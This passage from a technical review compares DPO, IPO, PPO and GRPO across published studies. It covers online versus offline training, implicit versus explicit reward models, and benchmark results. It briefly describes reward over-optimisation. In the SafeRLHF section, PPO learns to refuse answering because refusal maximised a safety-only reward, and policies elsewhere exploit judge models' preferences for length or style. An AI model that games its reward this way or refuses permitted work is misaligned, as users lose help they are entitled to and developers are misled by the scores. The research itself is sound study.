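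Offline policies classified the dataset's pairs more accurately, assigning the higher implicit reward to the preferred response in 60–70% of them. Online policies did so in slightly less than half, but wrote better responses. Online training never requires a policy to classify a fixed set of pairs, because the pairs change as the policy does. The probability of the dataset's preferred responses also fell in every run, and it fell most in the offline runs.

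Only data close to the starting policy reliably helped offline training. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model gave better results than pairs with responses from two later versions of the online policy, even when those versions differed greatly in quality.

According to Tang and colleagues, Tajwar and colleagues (2024) found no clear gain from fresh responses when the responses that the reward model scores highest are already within the range of the offline data. In that case, offline training can directly raise the probability of those high-scoring responses. Tang and colleagues didn't investigate this condition, so it's unclear whether it explains the Chat Arena results.

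### Online IPO as a game

Ordinary IPO rewards a response for beating responses from a fixed data source. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the policy itself becomes the source, so each response has to beat the policy's other responses. Training can stop only at a policy that satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(P(y preferred to π)/τ) / Z

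where P(y preferred to π) is the probability that people prefer y to a response sampled from π. The policy appears on both sides, so it is the best reply to itself. In game theory, this is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The players here are two policies, each trying to write the preferred response while paying a KL penalty.

The difference is clearest when preferences are cyclic. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% and C beats A 90%, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. If the responses in the dataset are 80% A, 10% B and 10% C, offline IPO at τ = 0.1 produces C 94% of the time, because C usually beats A. A policy that always chose B would beat this one most of the time. The equilibrium policy gives each response a probability of one third, and no other policy can beat it more than half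 the time.

Calandriello and colleagues also prove that online IPO's average update equals that of self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which the policy maximises its chance of beating a copy of itself, minus the KL penalty. This follows from expanding the squared loss. On the policy's own samples, the h² term acts as a KL penalty, as in DPO, and the term in h raises the win probability. Online IPO is therefore reinforcement learning on average, although it looks like supervised learning. Each update uses both responses in a pair, which can make the update less noisy.

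Online DPO generally has a different solution from online IPO. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, online DPO training can stop at the policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward, as with offline DPO and PPO. When there are only two possible responses, online DPO and online IPO agree only if people have no preference between the two responses.

### How sampling moves the optimum

Even with unlimited data, the source of the responses can change which policy is best (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*). IPO's reward depends on which responses the source usually produces. DPO's optimum doesn't depend on the source if preferences follow Bradley-Terry, the data cover every response and the policy can assign any probabilities to the responses.

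Suppose A, B and C have Bradley-Terry scores of 1, 0 and −3, and the reference policy makes them equally likely. The last two columns show how many times as likely A is as B after training:

| Shares of A, B and C in the data | IPO, τ = 0.1 | DPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5%, 90% | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 8.2 | 2.7 |

A and B both beat C nearly every time, so comparisons with C hardly separate them. As the data source improves and produces C less often, IPO favours A over B more strongly. Chen, He and colleagues prove that this happens whenever preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, a few good responses are far better than a long tail of poor ones, and the good responses are not too close to one another. An online policy usually improves as it trains, so online IPO concentrates the policy on fewer responses than IPO trained on a fixed, even sample.

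When preferences don't fit Bradley-Terry, sampling can also change which response comes first. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. If all three appear equally often in the data, A's average win probability is 0.51 and B's is 0.66, so IPO favours B even though people slightly prefer A to either alternative. If 98% of the responses are A, IPO favours A. Chen, He and colleagues prove that whenever one response beats all the others, some sampling distribution makes IPO rank it first. But no single distribution works for every set of preferences, so a developer would have to know something about the preferences before choosing how to sample.

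### Repeated rounds

Chen, He and colleagues prove that running IPO repeatedly, each time on responses from the latest policy, can make the policy oscillate or collapse onto very few responses. They report similar behaviour for DPO.

In the circular example, the policy oscillates when τ = 0.1. The first round of IPO produced C 94% of the time. If the next round samples from that policy and keeps the original reference, the new policy produces B 96% of the time. The round after that produces A 97% of the time, and the next one returns to C. With τ = 1, the policy settles within three rounds, producing A, B and C about one third of the time each. The policy overshoots at τ = 0.1 because each round trains to completion against a fixed opponent. Online IPO samples again after each small update, so it can't overshoot as far.

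A consistent preference and a moving reference policy are enough to cause collapse, even without reward model errors. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, and the policy initially gives each a 50% probability. One round of IPO at τ = 0.1 raises A's probability to 73%. If the developer then makes the trained policy the new reference each round, every round adds the same amount to the log-odds, and A's probability reaches 99.3% after five rounds. With the original reference, it would have stayed at 73%. Chen, He and colleagues also identify settings that guarantee convergence by limiting how strongly each round updates the policy, how much the round relies on the policy's own samples and how far the reference moves.

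### Implicit and explicit rewards

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they left open how well it would generalise to unfamiliar data compared with a separate reward model, though their early results suggested little difference. Swamy and colleagues later cited Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, as evidence that DPO's implicit reward generalises worse than an ordinary reward model.

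The difference is puzzling because the two can share the same network, data and loss. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to how each one calculates a reward. An explicit reward model applies a single linear layer to the network's internal representation of the whole response. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so training on one also affects the others. The implicit reward instead sums the log-probabilities of the response's particular tokens, and a paraphrase contains different tokens.

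Razin, Lin and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which responses are one token long and training changes only the network's last layer. In a language model, that layer has a separate set of weights for each token, and training on a pair changes only the weights for its two tokens. The implicit reward's accuracy therefore stays at 50% when it ranks two tokens that were both absent from the data. An explicit reward model can rank them correctly if their representations resemble those of tokens in the data in the right way.

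To test this in ordinary training, they wrote four responses agreeing with a statement and four disagreeing, and trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were about 2% accurate. Guessing would give 50%, so training had mostly reversed the implicit models' ranking of the paraphrases. This resembles likelihood displacement between similar responses.

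The results on real data were less extreme. Razin, Lin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. Explicit reward models usually did better than implicit rewards on ordinary held-out pairs and on paraphrased or translated responses. On mathematics and code, which were new to the models, implicit rewards did as well or better. A policy in training often rewords familiar content, so the weakness of implicit rewards on paraphrases could matter for over-optimisation. But these experiments measured ranking accuracy, not the quality of policies trained with the models.

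### An explicit model without fresh responses

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, compared explicit and implicit reward models on newly generated responses. They labelled the Anthropic dialogues with a gold-standard reward model based on Mistral 7B, then trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The explicit and implicit models started from the same checkpoint. The explicit model was more accurate at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses to a prompt, at every number of responses tested.

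Zhang and colleagues then developed DP3O, which uses the explicit model without generating new responses. It keeps DPO's fixed pairs but mixes the recorded labels with the explicit model's estimated probabilities. If the model estimates that 70% of people would prefer the recorded winner, the policy's target moves from 100% towards 70%.

The table gives the 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rates, averaged over comparisons with the starting model and with the dataset's preferred responses. The last two columns give the win rates after training with some of the labels reversed at random.

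| | Original labels | 30% reversed | 45% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With the original labels, DP3O closed about half the gap between offline and iterative DPO using only the old responses. Zhang and colleagues call its performance comparable to iterative DPO's, but it was still almost five points behind, and a likely reason is that iterative DPO uses fresh responses. Two forms of label smoothing did worse than ordinary DPO, so DP3O's improvement came from information about which pairs were close. Estimates from an implicit reward model helped less than those from an explicit one.

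Iterative DPO did best when the labels were good and by far the worst when 45% of them were wrong. Its win rate with those labels fell from 19.3% after the first round to 11.3% after the third. The preference model had learned little from these noisy comparisons, and each round trained the policy further on the preference model's mistakes. Fresh responses thus increase the effect of the preference model, whether or not it is accurate.

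### A reward model adds no information

A reward model's information about people's preferences comes only from the comparisons and the language model's earlier training. Labelling fresh responses adds none, because processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any (the data processing inequality). Swamy and colleagues ask why the two-stage method should then do better than DPO, which uses the comparisons directly. They prove that, if training is exact and both models can express the same rewards, the two methods give the same result for any number of comparisons and any coverage.

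In practice, the two-stage method did better. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries, using the DPO loss both offline and online. For the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the researchers trained the policy with DPO on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, and the gap was about as large when they used smaller fractions of the comparisons. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO on the same comparisons.

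They argue that judging a summary is easier than writing one, so a simple reward model can fit the comparisons with less data than a policy needs. Reinforcement learning then only has to find the best policy for that simple reward, while offline DPO has to search among all policies, including those that are best only for very complicated rewards. Shi and colleagues similarly argue that a policy has more to learn from the comparisons than a reward model does.

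Swamy and colleagues first tested other explanations. Online DPO barely improved with nearly three times as many prompts, so extra samples alone don't seem to make the optimisation easier. It still improved the offline policy even when every comparison was between the starting model's own summaries, so the reward model's advantage doesn't depend on more varied data. Explicit reward models were more accurate than implicit ones on held-out pairs, even when the implicit ones had no reference policy.

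They then tested their explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple. If writing became as easy as judging, the advantage of online training should disappear. With two-word summaries, online DPO improved the offline policy by only about 1 point. It gave no improvement when ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, replaced the judge. To judge summaries by this measure, a model would have to know the human-written summary, which it could then copy.

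Other explanations also fit these two results. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them and fresh responses add less. With ROUGE-L, the reward model isn't given the human-written summary, so its scores for new posts may be inaccurate. That would remove the advantage of online training however hard good summaries are to write.

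Razin, Lin and colleagues give a more direct reason for doubt, although they attribute the idea they test to other papers. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is generally thought to be hard. The implicit reward was 99.3% accurate on new examples, compared with 98.0% for the explicit one, yet the model couldn't generate a single correct route. They also prove that correct answers can lead by δ in implicit reward without their total probability growing by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). At β = 0.1, a one-point lead therefore requires at most about a 22,000-fold increase, which makes no practical difference if the probability starts at 10⁻³⁰.

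So an implicit reward model can learn to tell good responses from bad ones without learning to generate good ones. The Hamiltonian model is an extreme example, since it classifies well but generates badly. The difficulty of generation therefore doesn't explain why implicit rewards are usually less accurate. It could still explain why DPO produces worse policies, because a policy has to generate responses.

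Zhang and colleagues question the assumption that implicit and explicit reward models can express the same rewards. When both were trained the same way on randomly reversed labels, an implicit model could memorise the labels, while an explicit one did no better than guessing. The explicit model therefore seems to be more restricted in practice, which protects it from fitting noise. This supports the idea that a reward model helps because it is simple, although that simplicity may come from how it calculates its scores rather than from the task.

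The data processing inequality also doesn't determine how much of the available information a training run uses. Offline DPO can leave some of it unused, and a reward model with fresh responses can recover more. One result from Swamy and colleagues helps to separate the effect of the reward model from that of the fresh responses. When all the responses came from the starting model, training on the reward model's labels worked about as well as training on the original GPT-4o labels. The improvement came from a further round on responses written by the DPO policy. As in Tang and colleagues' shuffled experiment, labels from a separate model weren't enough without responses close to the current policy. In both experiments, the labels recorded only which response won. DP3O's labels also record how close the choice was, which may be why it improved on DPO with the old responses.

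### What is left for the loss

These gaps between online and offline training appeared without any change of loss, so the loss can't be their only cause. But the loss does affect how much harm old responses do. When Tang and colleagues used supervised training on each pair's winner, shuffled data from an online run worked about as well as sampling during training. With IPO, the same shuffling removed most of the advantage of online training on every dataset except Chat Arena. A loss that also trains the policy against the rejected response seems to depend more on responses that the current policy would write.

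When the methods train on fresh responses and use the same preference model, the choice of loss explains less of the difference between them. Online IPO makes the same average update as reinforcement learning on win probabilities, and online DPO can have the same solution as PPO when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. However, IPO and PPO still treat near-certain preferences differently, and online DPO may take a worse path to its solution, as Shi and colleagues found when reward differences were large.

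None of these losses corrects the preference model's mistakes. Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation with PPO, Tang and colleagues with online IPO, and Raychev and colleagues with online DPO. The three experiments used different models and judges, so their curves don't show which loss would do best with the same flawed preference model. Tang and colleagues left out PPO because it needs fresh samples and so has no offline version to compare. That doesn't rule out comparing PPO with online IPO or online DPO.

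## What head-to-head benchmarks show

Published benchmarks of PPO against DPO usually compare complete training recipes, which differ in the loss, the source of the responses, whether there is a separate reward model, and how much effort went into tuning. The results show which recipe produced the better model in a particular setting, but they are weaker evidence about which loss over-optimises.

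In 2024, Xu and colleagues noted that the most successful chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude, were trained with PPO, while the best results on academic benchmarks often came from DPO. To find out whether better tuning of PPO would change the academic results, they tested both methods on two dialogue datasets and two sets of programming problems.

### Dialogue

The first test compared PPO and DPO by using each to train the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. GPT-4 judged the two models' responses to 100 test prompts twice, with the order swapped, and inconsistent verdicts counted as ties. PPO won on 42 prompts and DPO on 30, with 28 ties. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least this large among the 72 decided prompts would occur about one time in five.

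Human judges also preferred PPO, by 45 to 29 with 26 ties, which makes it less likely that its lead is due to chance. But they agreed with GPT-4's verdict only 60% of the time, compared with about 35% expected by chance if a tie counts as a verdict.

PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, at 36 to 28 according to GPT-4 and 38 to 33 according to people. Xu and colleagues also scored the responses with OpenAssistant's reward model, which they had not used in training, and had GPT-4 compare them with the preferred responses in the dataset:

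| | OpenAssistant reward | Wins against dataset response | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | not reported | not reported |
| DPO | 0.611 | 55 | 24 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 55 | 27 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 57 | 22 |

Iterative DPO closes about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO when OpenAssistant's reward model scores the outputs, but the three methods get similar results when GPT-4 judges them. One possible reason why the two evaluations differ is that PPO and iterative DPO both trained against a learned reward model. If that model makes some of the same mistakes as OpenAssistant's, the scores in the first column are too high for both methods.

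Xu and colleagues also tuned the two methods by different amounts. For DPO, they tried several batch sizes and three values of β, from 0.05 to 0.2, and trained for two passes over the data. For PPO, they trained for five passes and kept the checkpoint with the highest validation score. PPO's reference policy also moved gradually towards the current policy during training, while ordinary DPO's stayed fixed. Later teams that searched more widely, on other datasets, usually found that DPO worked best at β = 0.01 or less, below the range Xu and colleagues tried.

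### Safety and distribution shift

The second dataset, SafeRLHF, has separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues marked the more helpful response as preferred when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They started from a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and evaluated the results with models released by the SafeRLHF team. Helpfulness in this table is relative to Beaver, a chat model from the same team.

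| | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after fine-tuning on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO, after fine-tuning on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

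Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's poor result to distribution shift, meaning that the responses in the comparisons differ from those the model would write. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe responses before DPO reduces this mismatch, and it raised the safety rate by 16 points. But this fine-tuning also teaches the model to give safe responses, so the closer match may not explain the whole gain.

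Without supervised fine-tuning, Code Llama solved an average of 0.24% of programming problems after DPO and 13.8% after PPO. With supervised fine-tuning first, it solved 12.8% after DPO and 15.1% after PPO. The untuned model could therefore learn the task, but not from DPO training on programs unlike its own.

Iterative DPO removes most of the distribution shift by training on the model's own responses. It became as safe as PPO but was still much less helpful, so distribution shift doesn't explain the whole difference between DPO and PPO.

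PPO also had a bad result on this dataset. When Xu and colleagues removed the pairs of two unsafe responses, PPO's helpfulness rose to 5.88 and its safety rate fell to 92.6%. When they also removed the pairs of two safe responses, helpfulness fell to −8.04 because the model often refused to answer. The remaining comparisons contained information only about safety, and refusing is always safe. DPO with the same filtering was safer and much more helpful, though it seems to have started from the model already fine-tuned on safe responses. PPO maximised the reward it was given, which was a disadvantage once that reward no longer reflected helpfulness.

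### Programming problems

In the programming experiments, PPO's reward depended on whether a program passed the tests, not on a learned reward model. The experiments therefore show how well each method improves a policy when the feedback is almost perfect, but they can't show how much PPO over-optimises such a model.

The first set, APPS, contains problems at several levels of difficulty. The table gives the share of problems that at least one of five generated programs solved:

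| | Introductory, 7B model | Introductory, 13B | Introductory, 34B | Competition level, 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 30.0% | 33.7% | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 20.9% | 33.0% | 34.2% | 3.7% |
| PPO | 29.4% | 36.4% | 44.4% | 9.1% |

PPO didn't improve on the supervised model at 7 billion parameters, but its advantage grew with model size. Iterative DPO was worse than the supervised model at every size.

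For iterative DPO, the model wrote five programs for each problem, and tests determined which were correct. When none were, as often happened, Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response. These pairs contrast a program the model would be unlikely to write with one it has just written. This brings back some of the mismatch that iterative DPO is meant to remove, which may help explain why it did so badly here.

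The second set, CodeContests, is harder. The 34-billion-parameter model generated 1,000 programs for each problem and submitted ten that passed the public tests. PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, the supervised model 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and ordinary DPO none. After one pass of training on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, the ordinary DPO model often produced meaningless fragments of code.

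There was no reward model to exploit, so this collapse must have another cause. It resembles cases where DPO moves probability to responses that no comparison covers, although Xu and colleagues did not trace where the probability went. They varied β only on the Anthropic dialogues and APPS, so a different β might have prevented the collapse on CodeContests.

### How much PPO depends on its settings

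PPO's strong results required several changes to its basic version. Xu and colleagues added them one at a time and measured the effect on dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter model and on APPS with a 34-billion-parameter one:

| | Dialogue reward | APPS introductory | APPS competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO, batch size 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
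| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| With a large batch as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| With a moving reference policy as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

Advantage normalisation rescales each batch's advantages to a standard range, which keeps update sizes more even. The default large batch was 512 responses.

Basic PPO cut the score on introductory APPS problems by more than half, and would have clearly lost to iterative DPO. Xu and colleagues emphasise the larger batch, but advantage normalisation produced the biggest gain at every difficulty level. With normalisation and a batch size of 64, PPO roughly matched the supervised model, so the small batch was only part of the problem.

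On dialogue, the same changes raised the reward by only 0.012. A team that tuned PPO on dialogue could easily conclude that its settings were adequate and then get poor results on code. This sensitivity to settings makes it hard to interpret any benchmark that PPO loses, including the original DPO experiments of 2023.

### Data, algorithm and reward model

*Unpacking DPO and PPO*, by a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, compares the methods on a wider range of tasks. The team used DPO and PPO to train Tülu 2, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, on five datasets, with at most about 61,000 comparisons from each. They tuned both methods in pilot runs on two of the datasets. PPO's reward model was the same size as the policy and was trained on the same comparisons as DPO. The final score averaged six categories of ability, covering 11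 benchmarks. The starting model scored 56.8.

| Source of the comparisons | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chat Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average, a difference the team reports as statistically significant. The gaps were larger on some individual skills, with PPO scoring 2.9 points higher on coding but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. DPO reduced the starting model's coding score on three of the five datasets, while PPO never did.

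PPO's average lead of 2.3 points on safety comes almost entirely from Chat Arena. Voters there seem to have preferred more toxic responses, and training on their votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. PPO did better here because it learned the recorded preferences less thoroughly, or at least applied them less to the safety tests.

The choice of data affected scores much more than the choice of method. Across 14 datasets tested with DPO, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Accurate labels seemed to matter more than good responses. Subsets of UltraFeedback with responses from strong, middling and weak models gave similar scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5. On the full UltraFeedback dataset, choosing the preferred response by averaging separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness gave 61.0, while using a single overall rating gave 60.3. That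 0.7-point difference is as large as the average difference between PPO and DPO.

The team ranks data as most important, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used in PPO training. The ranking of the algorithm above the reward model depends on small differences. On UltraFeedback, changing from DPO to PPO added 1.2 points, and changing from a 13-billion to a 70-billion-parameter reward model added another 0.6. Most of that 0.6-point gain came from school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

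A reward model's test scores were a poor predictor of how well the policy trained with it would perform. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models can pick the better of two responses, a 13-billion-parameter model scored 61.0 when trained on UltraFeedback and 79.8 when trained on a larger mixture of data. But the policy trained with the second model was slightly worse, averaging 61.6 instead of 62.2. The 70-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback also worked well with a weaker KL penalty than the 13-billion-parameter model did, which fits Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that larger reward models are harder to over-optimise.

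The team repeated the comparison on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with the same settings. DPO scored 64.1 and PPO 64.9, or 65.8 with the larger reward model. Their text calls DPO the better method here, but PPO's scores are higher. When they added mathematics and coding prompts to PPO's training, the average fell to 58.9, below the starting model's 61.3, and reasoning fell from 60.8 to 40.6. The same change had lowered the Llama 2 model's score by only 0.4 points. A Llama 3 comparison using only the mixed prompts for PPO would have put it five points below DPO.

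In all these comparisons, PPO trains on fresh responses and uses a separate reward model, while DPO does neither. So PPO's small average lead can't be attributed to its loss function.

### DPO and IPO after equal tuning

DPO and IPO are easier to compare because they can use the same pipeline. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tested them alongside six other losses on a fixed set of preference comparisons. In most settings, they tried at least six penalty strengths per loss and up to four learning rates per strength. The project took about 651 GPU-days, far more than most comparisons of this kind.

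For 500 Reddit posts, GPT-4o compared summaries from a trained 3-billion-parameter Llama model with those in the dataset. DPO won 91.2% of the comparisons and IPO 91.4%. On Arena-Hard, with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, DPO scored 19.0% and IPO 19.1%, with a margin of error of nearly two points. That model had scored 2.6% before preference training, so both losses improved it greatly and by about the same amount.

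*Unpacking DPO and PPO* also cites a 2024 Hugging Face comparison to support the view that DPO and its variants largely perform alike.

The best settings help to explain the tie. Gorbatovski and colleagues write the IPO loss in its original form, so its penalty strength is τ. The last row applies the rule for close preferences from earlier, by which DPO moves a policy about as far as IPO when β is four times τ:

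| | Summaries, Llama 3B | UltraFeedback, Llama 3B | UltraFeedback, Llama 8B | UltraFeedback, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best β for DPO | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Best τ for IPO | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| β equivalent to that τ | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

On the two larger models, separate searches led to almost equivalent penalties, both very weak. Training changes the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by an amount h. At τ = 0.001, IPO's target for h is 500. At β = 0.003, DPO's weight on a pair falls from 0.5 to 0.12 only when h reaches about 667. When h is 100, the update on a pair is still at 80% of its initial strength under IPO and 85% under DPO.

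So the finite target that distinguishes IPO may hardly have affected these runs. Tuning for the best benchmark score seems to have produced settings where the two losses behave almost identically. The tie is useful to a developer who tunes carefully, but it doesn't show what happens when h is large, where the two losses should over-optimise differently.

IPO is also easy to misconfigure. Its loss compares h with a fixed number, so the result depends on whether the code sums or averages the log-probabilities of a response's tokens. Gorbatovski and colleagues sum them. For responses of 200 tokens, averaging makes h 200 times smaller, so a target of 500 for the averaged h is equivalent to a target of 100,000 for the summed h. A value of τ that works well in one implementation may be useless in another, and a benchmark that reused it could make IPO look far worse than it is.

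The clearest difference in the study was between pairwise and pointwise losses. Pairwise losses, which include DPO and IPO, depend only on the gap between the scores of the two responses. Pointwise losses raise the score of the preferred response and lower that of the rejected one separately. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the four pairwise losses scored between 19.0% and 21.5% on Arena-Hard, and the four pointwise losses scored between 13.5% and 17.3%. Eight losses can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so the probability that all four pairwise losses would outscore all four pointwise losses by chance is 1 in 70, or 0.014. Mistral 7B showed the same separation, but the two types differed little on the summaries and the smaller UltraFeedback model.

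This result complicates the case against pairwise losses, which let both responses lose probability together. Pointwise losses respond to such shifts, yet their final scores were worse. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise training uses some of the model's capacity on pairs it already ranks correctly, leaving less for difficult ones. Controlling both probabilities might still delay a decline later in training, which these scores don't measure.

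### IPO, PPO and GRPO on one small model

GRPO, a variant of PPO with no value network, has replaced PPO in many recent comparisons. Reddy and colleagues tested IPO, PPO and GRPO on reducing social bias in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. They used the same learning rate for all three methods and made three passes over about 21,000 prompts.

BOLD and RealToxicityPrompts measure the toxicity of the text a model generates, so lower scores are better. BBQ contains questions that can't be answered from the information given, and measures how often the model's answer reflects this instead of a stereotype.

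| | BOLD | RealToxicityPrompts | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.029 | 0.028 | 27.5% |
| IPO | 0.022 | 0.023 | 28.2% |
| PPO | 0.027 | 0.026 | 30.0% |
| GRPO, 2 responses per prompt | 0.024 | 0.024 | 27.8% |
| GRPO, 4 responses | 0.014 | 0.020 | 31.2% |
| GRPO, 8 responses | 0.012 | 0.012 | 37.8% |

IPO did better than PPO on the toxicity tests but worse on BBQ. IPO trained on preferred and rejected responses to the prompts, while PPO and GRPO used a small reward model trained on a separate set of sentences that language models had ranked for bias. The results may depend as much on these different sources of preferences as on the methods.

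GRPO's lead depends on the number of responses per prompt. With two, it was no better than IPO on any of the three tests. Reddy and colleagues attribute the improvement with larger groups to comparing each response with the group's average. But larger groups also give the reward model many more responses to score, so some of the improvement could come from more data. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GRPO again did best on the toxicity tests, but all three methods made BBQ results worse.

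### Offline DPO for research agents

Research agents are language models that search the web over many steps to answer a difficult question. Their developers have mostly used online training. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists eight earlier systems, of which six combine offline and online stages, one uses only online training, and one uses only offline training.

Online training is expensive for search agents because every response requires real searches. In a trial with an 8-billion-parameter model, 50 steps of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained OffSeeker, an 8-billion-parameter agent, entirely offline. They first fine-tuned it on 33,000 successful searches by stronger models, then applied DPO to about 21,000 preference pairs.

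After supervised fine-tuning, the agent produced the responses in those pairs, and another language model scored them. DPO therefore began with data from its own reference policy, which avoided much of the distribution shift that Xu and colleagues had found harmful.

DPO raised the agent's scores on all six benchmarks, by between 1 and 3.9 points. For comparison, the table shows how much the last training stage added for three agents on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent web searching, and on its Chinese version:

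| Agent | Last stage | BrowseComp, before and after | Chinese version, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker, 8B | Offline DPO | 10.6 to 12.8 | 24.2 to 26.6 |
| DeepDive, 9B | Online reinforcement learning | 5.6 to 6.3 | 15.7 to 15.1 |
| WebSailor-v2, 30B | Online reinforcement learning | 24.4 to 35.3 | 28.3 to 44.1 |

The results from Zhou and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that strong agents don't need online reinforcement learning. OffSeeker did slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter WebSailor on the Chinese questions, scoring 26.6 against 25.5, but was far behind the newer WebSailor-v2. WebExplorer, which is the same size as OffSeeker but did use online reinforcement learning, beat it on three of the six benchmarks and lost on the other three.

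The agents also had different training data and starting models, and most of OffSeeker's performance came from supervised fine-tuning. A controlled test would start from OffSeeker's fine-tuned model and compare DPO with a full GRPO run on the same questions. The 50-step trial was meant to measure costs and is too short to serve as that test. Still, a team with a limited budget may prefer a two-point gain with no search fees during training to a larger gain that costs thousands of dollars.

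### What a final score leaves out

Over-optimisation is a change during training, so a benchmark score from a single checkpoint cannot show it. For example, one policy trained by Raychev and colleagues fell so far from its peak that it scored below a policy trained with a different judge. Comparing their peak scores might have reversed the ranking.

Careful tuning makes final scores fairer, but it also hides over-optimisation. Developers who choose the settings or checkpoint with the best result report something close to the peak, so two methods with the same peak will tie even if one collapses soon afterwards and the other stays level. Agarwal and colleagues saw much the same pattern, in which only the logistic loss collapsed after its peak. The tie between tuned DPO and tuned IPO is therefore compatible with IPO being safer than DPO when trained for too long.

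The choice of benchmark also determines whether over-optimisation is visible. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports that when PPO training continued for longer, scores on AlpacaEval kept improving while those on IFEval and GSM8K fell. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge responses, whereas IFEval and GSM8K check them against fixed criteria.

Language models used as judges tend to favour longer responses, so AlpacaEval 2 also publishes a win rate adjusted for length. The adjustment can change which method comes first. In one of Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, DPO had an unadjusted win rate of 20.0% and ORPO, another pairwise loss, had 17.8%. After adjustment, ORPO led by 24.1% to 23.4%, although that gap is within the margin of error.

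Adjusting for length doesn't remove a judge model's preferences about tone, layout or stock phrases. A policy can learn those too, especially if a similar language model labelled its training data, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback. A higher win rate may then come from matching those preferences more closely, and we can't tell this from a real improvement in the answers by looking at the score alone.
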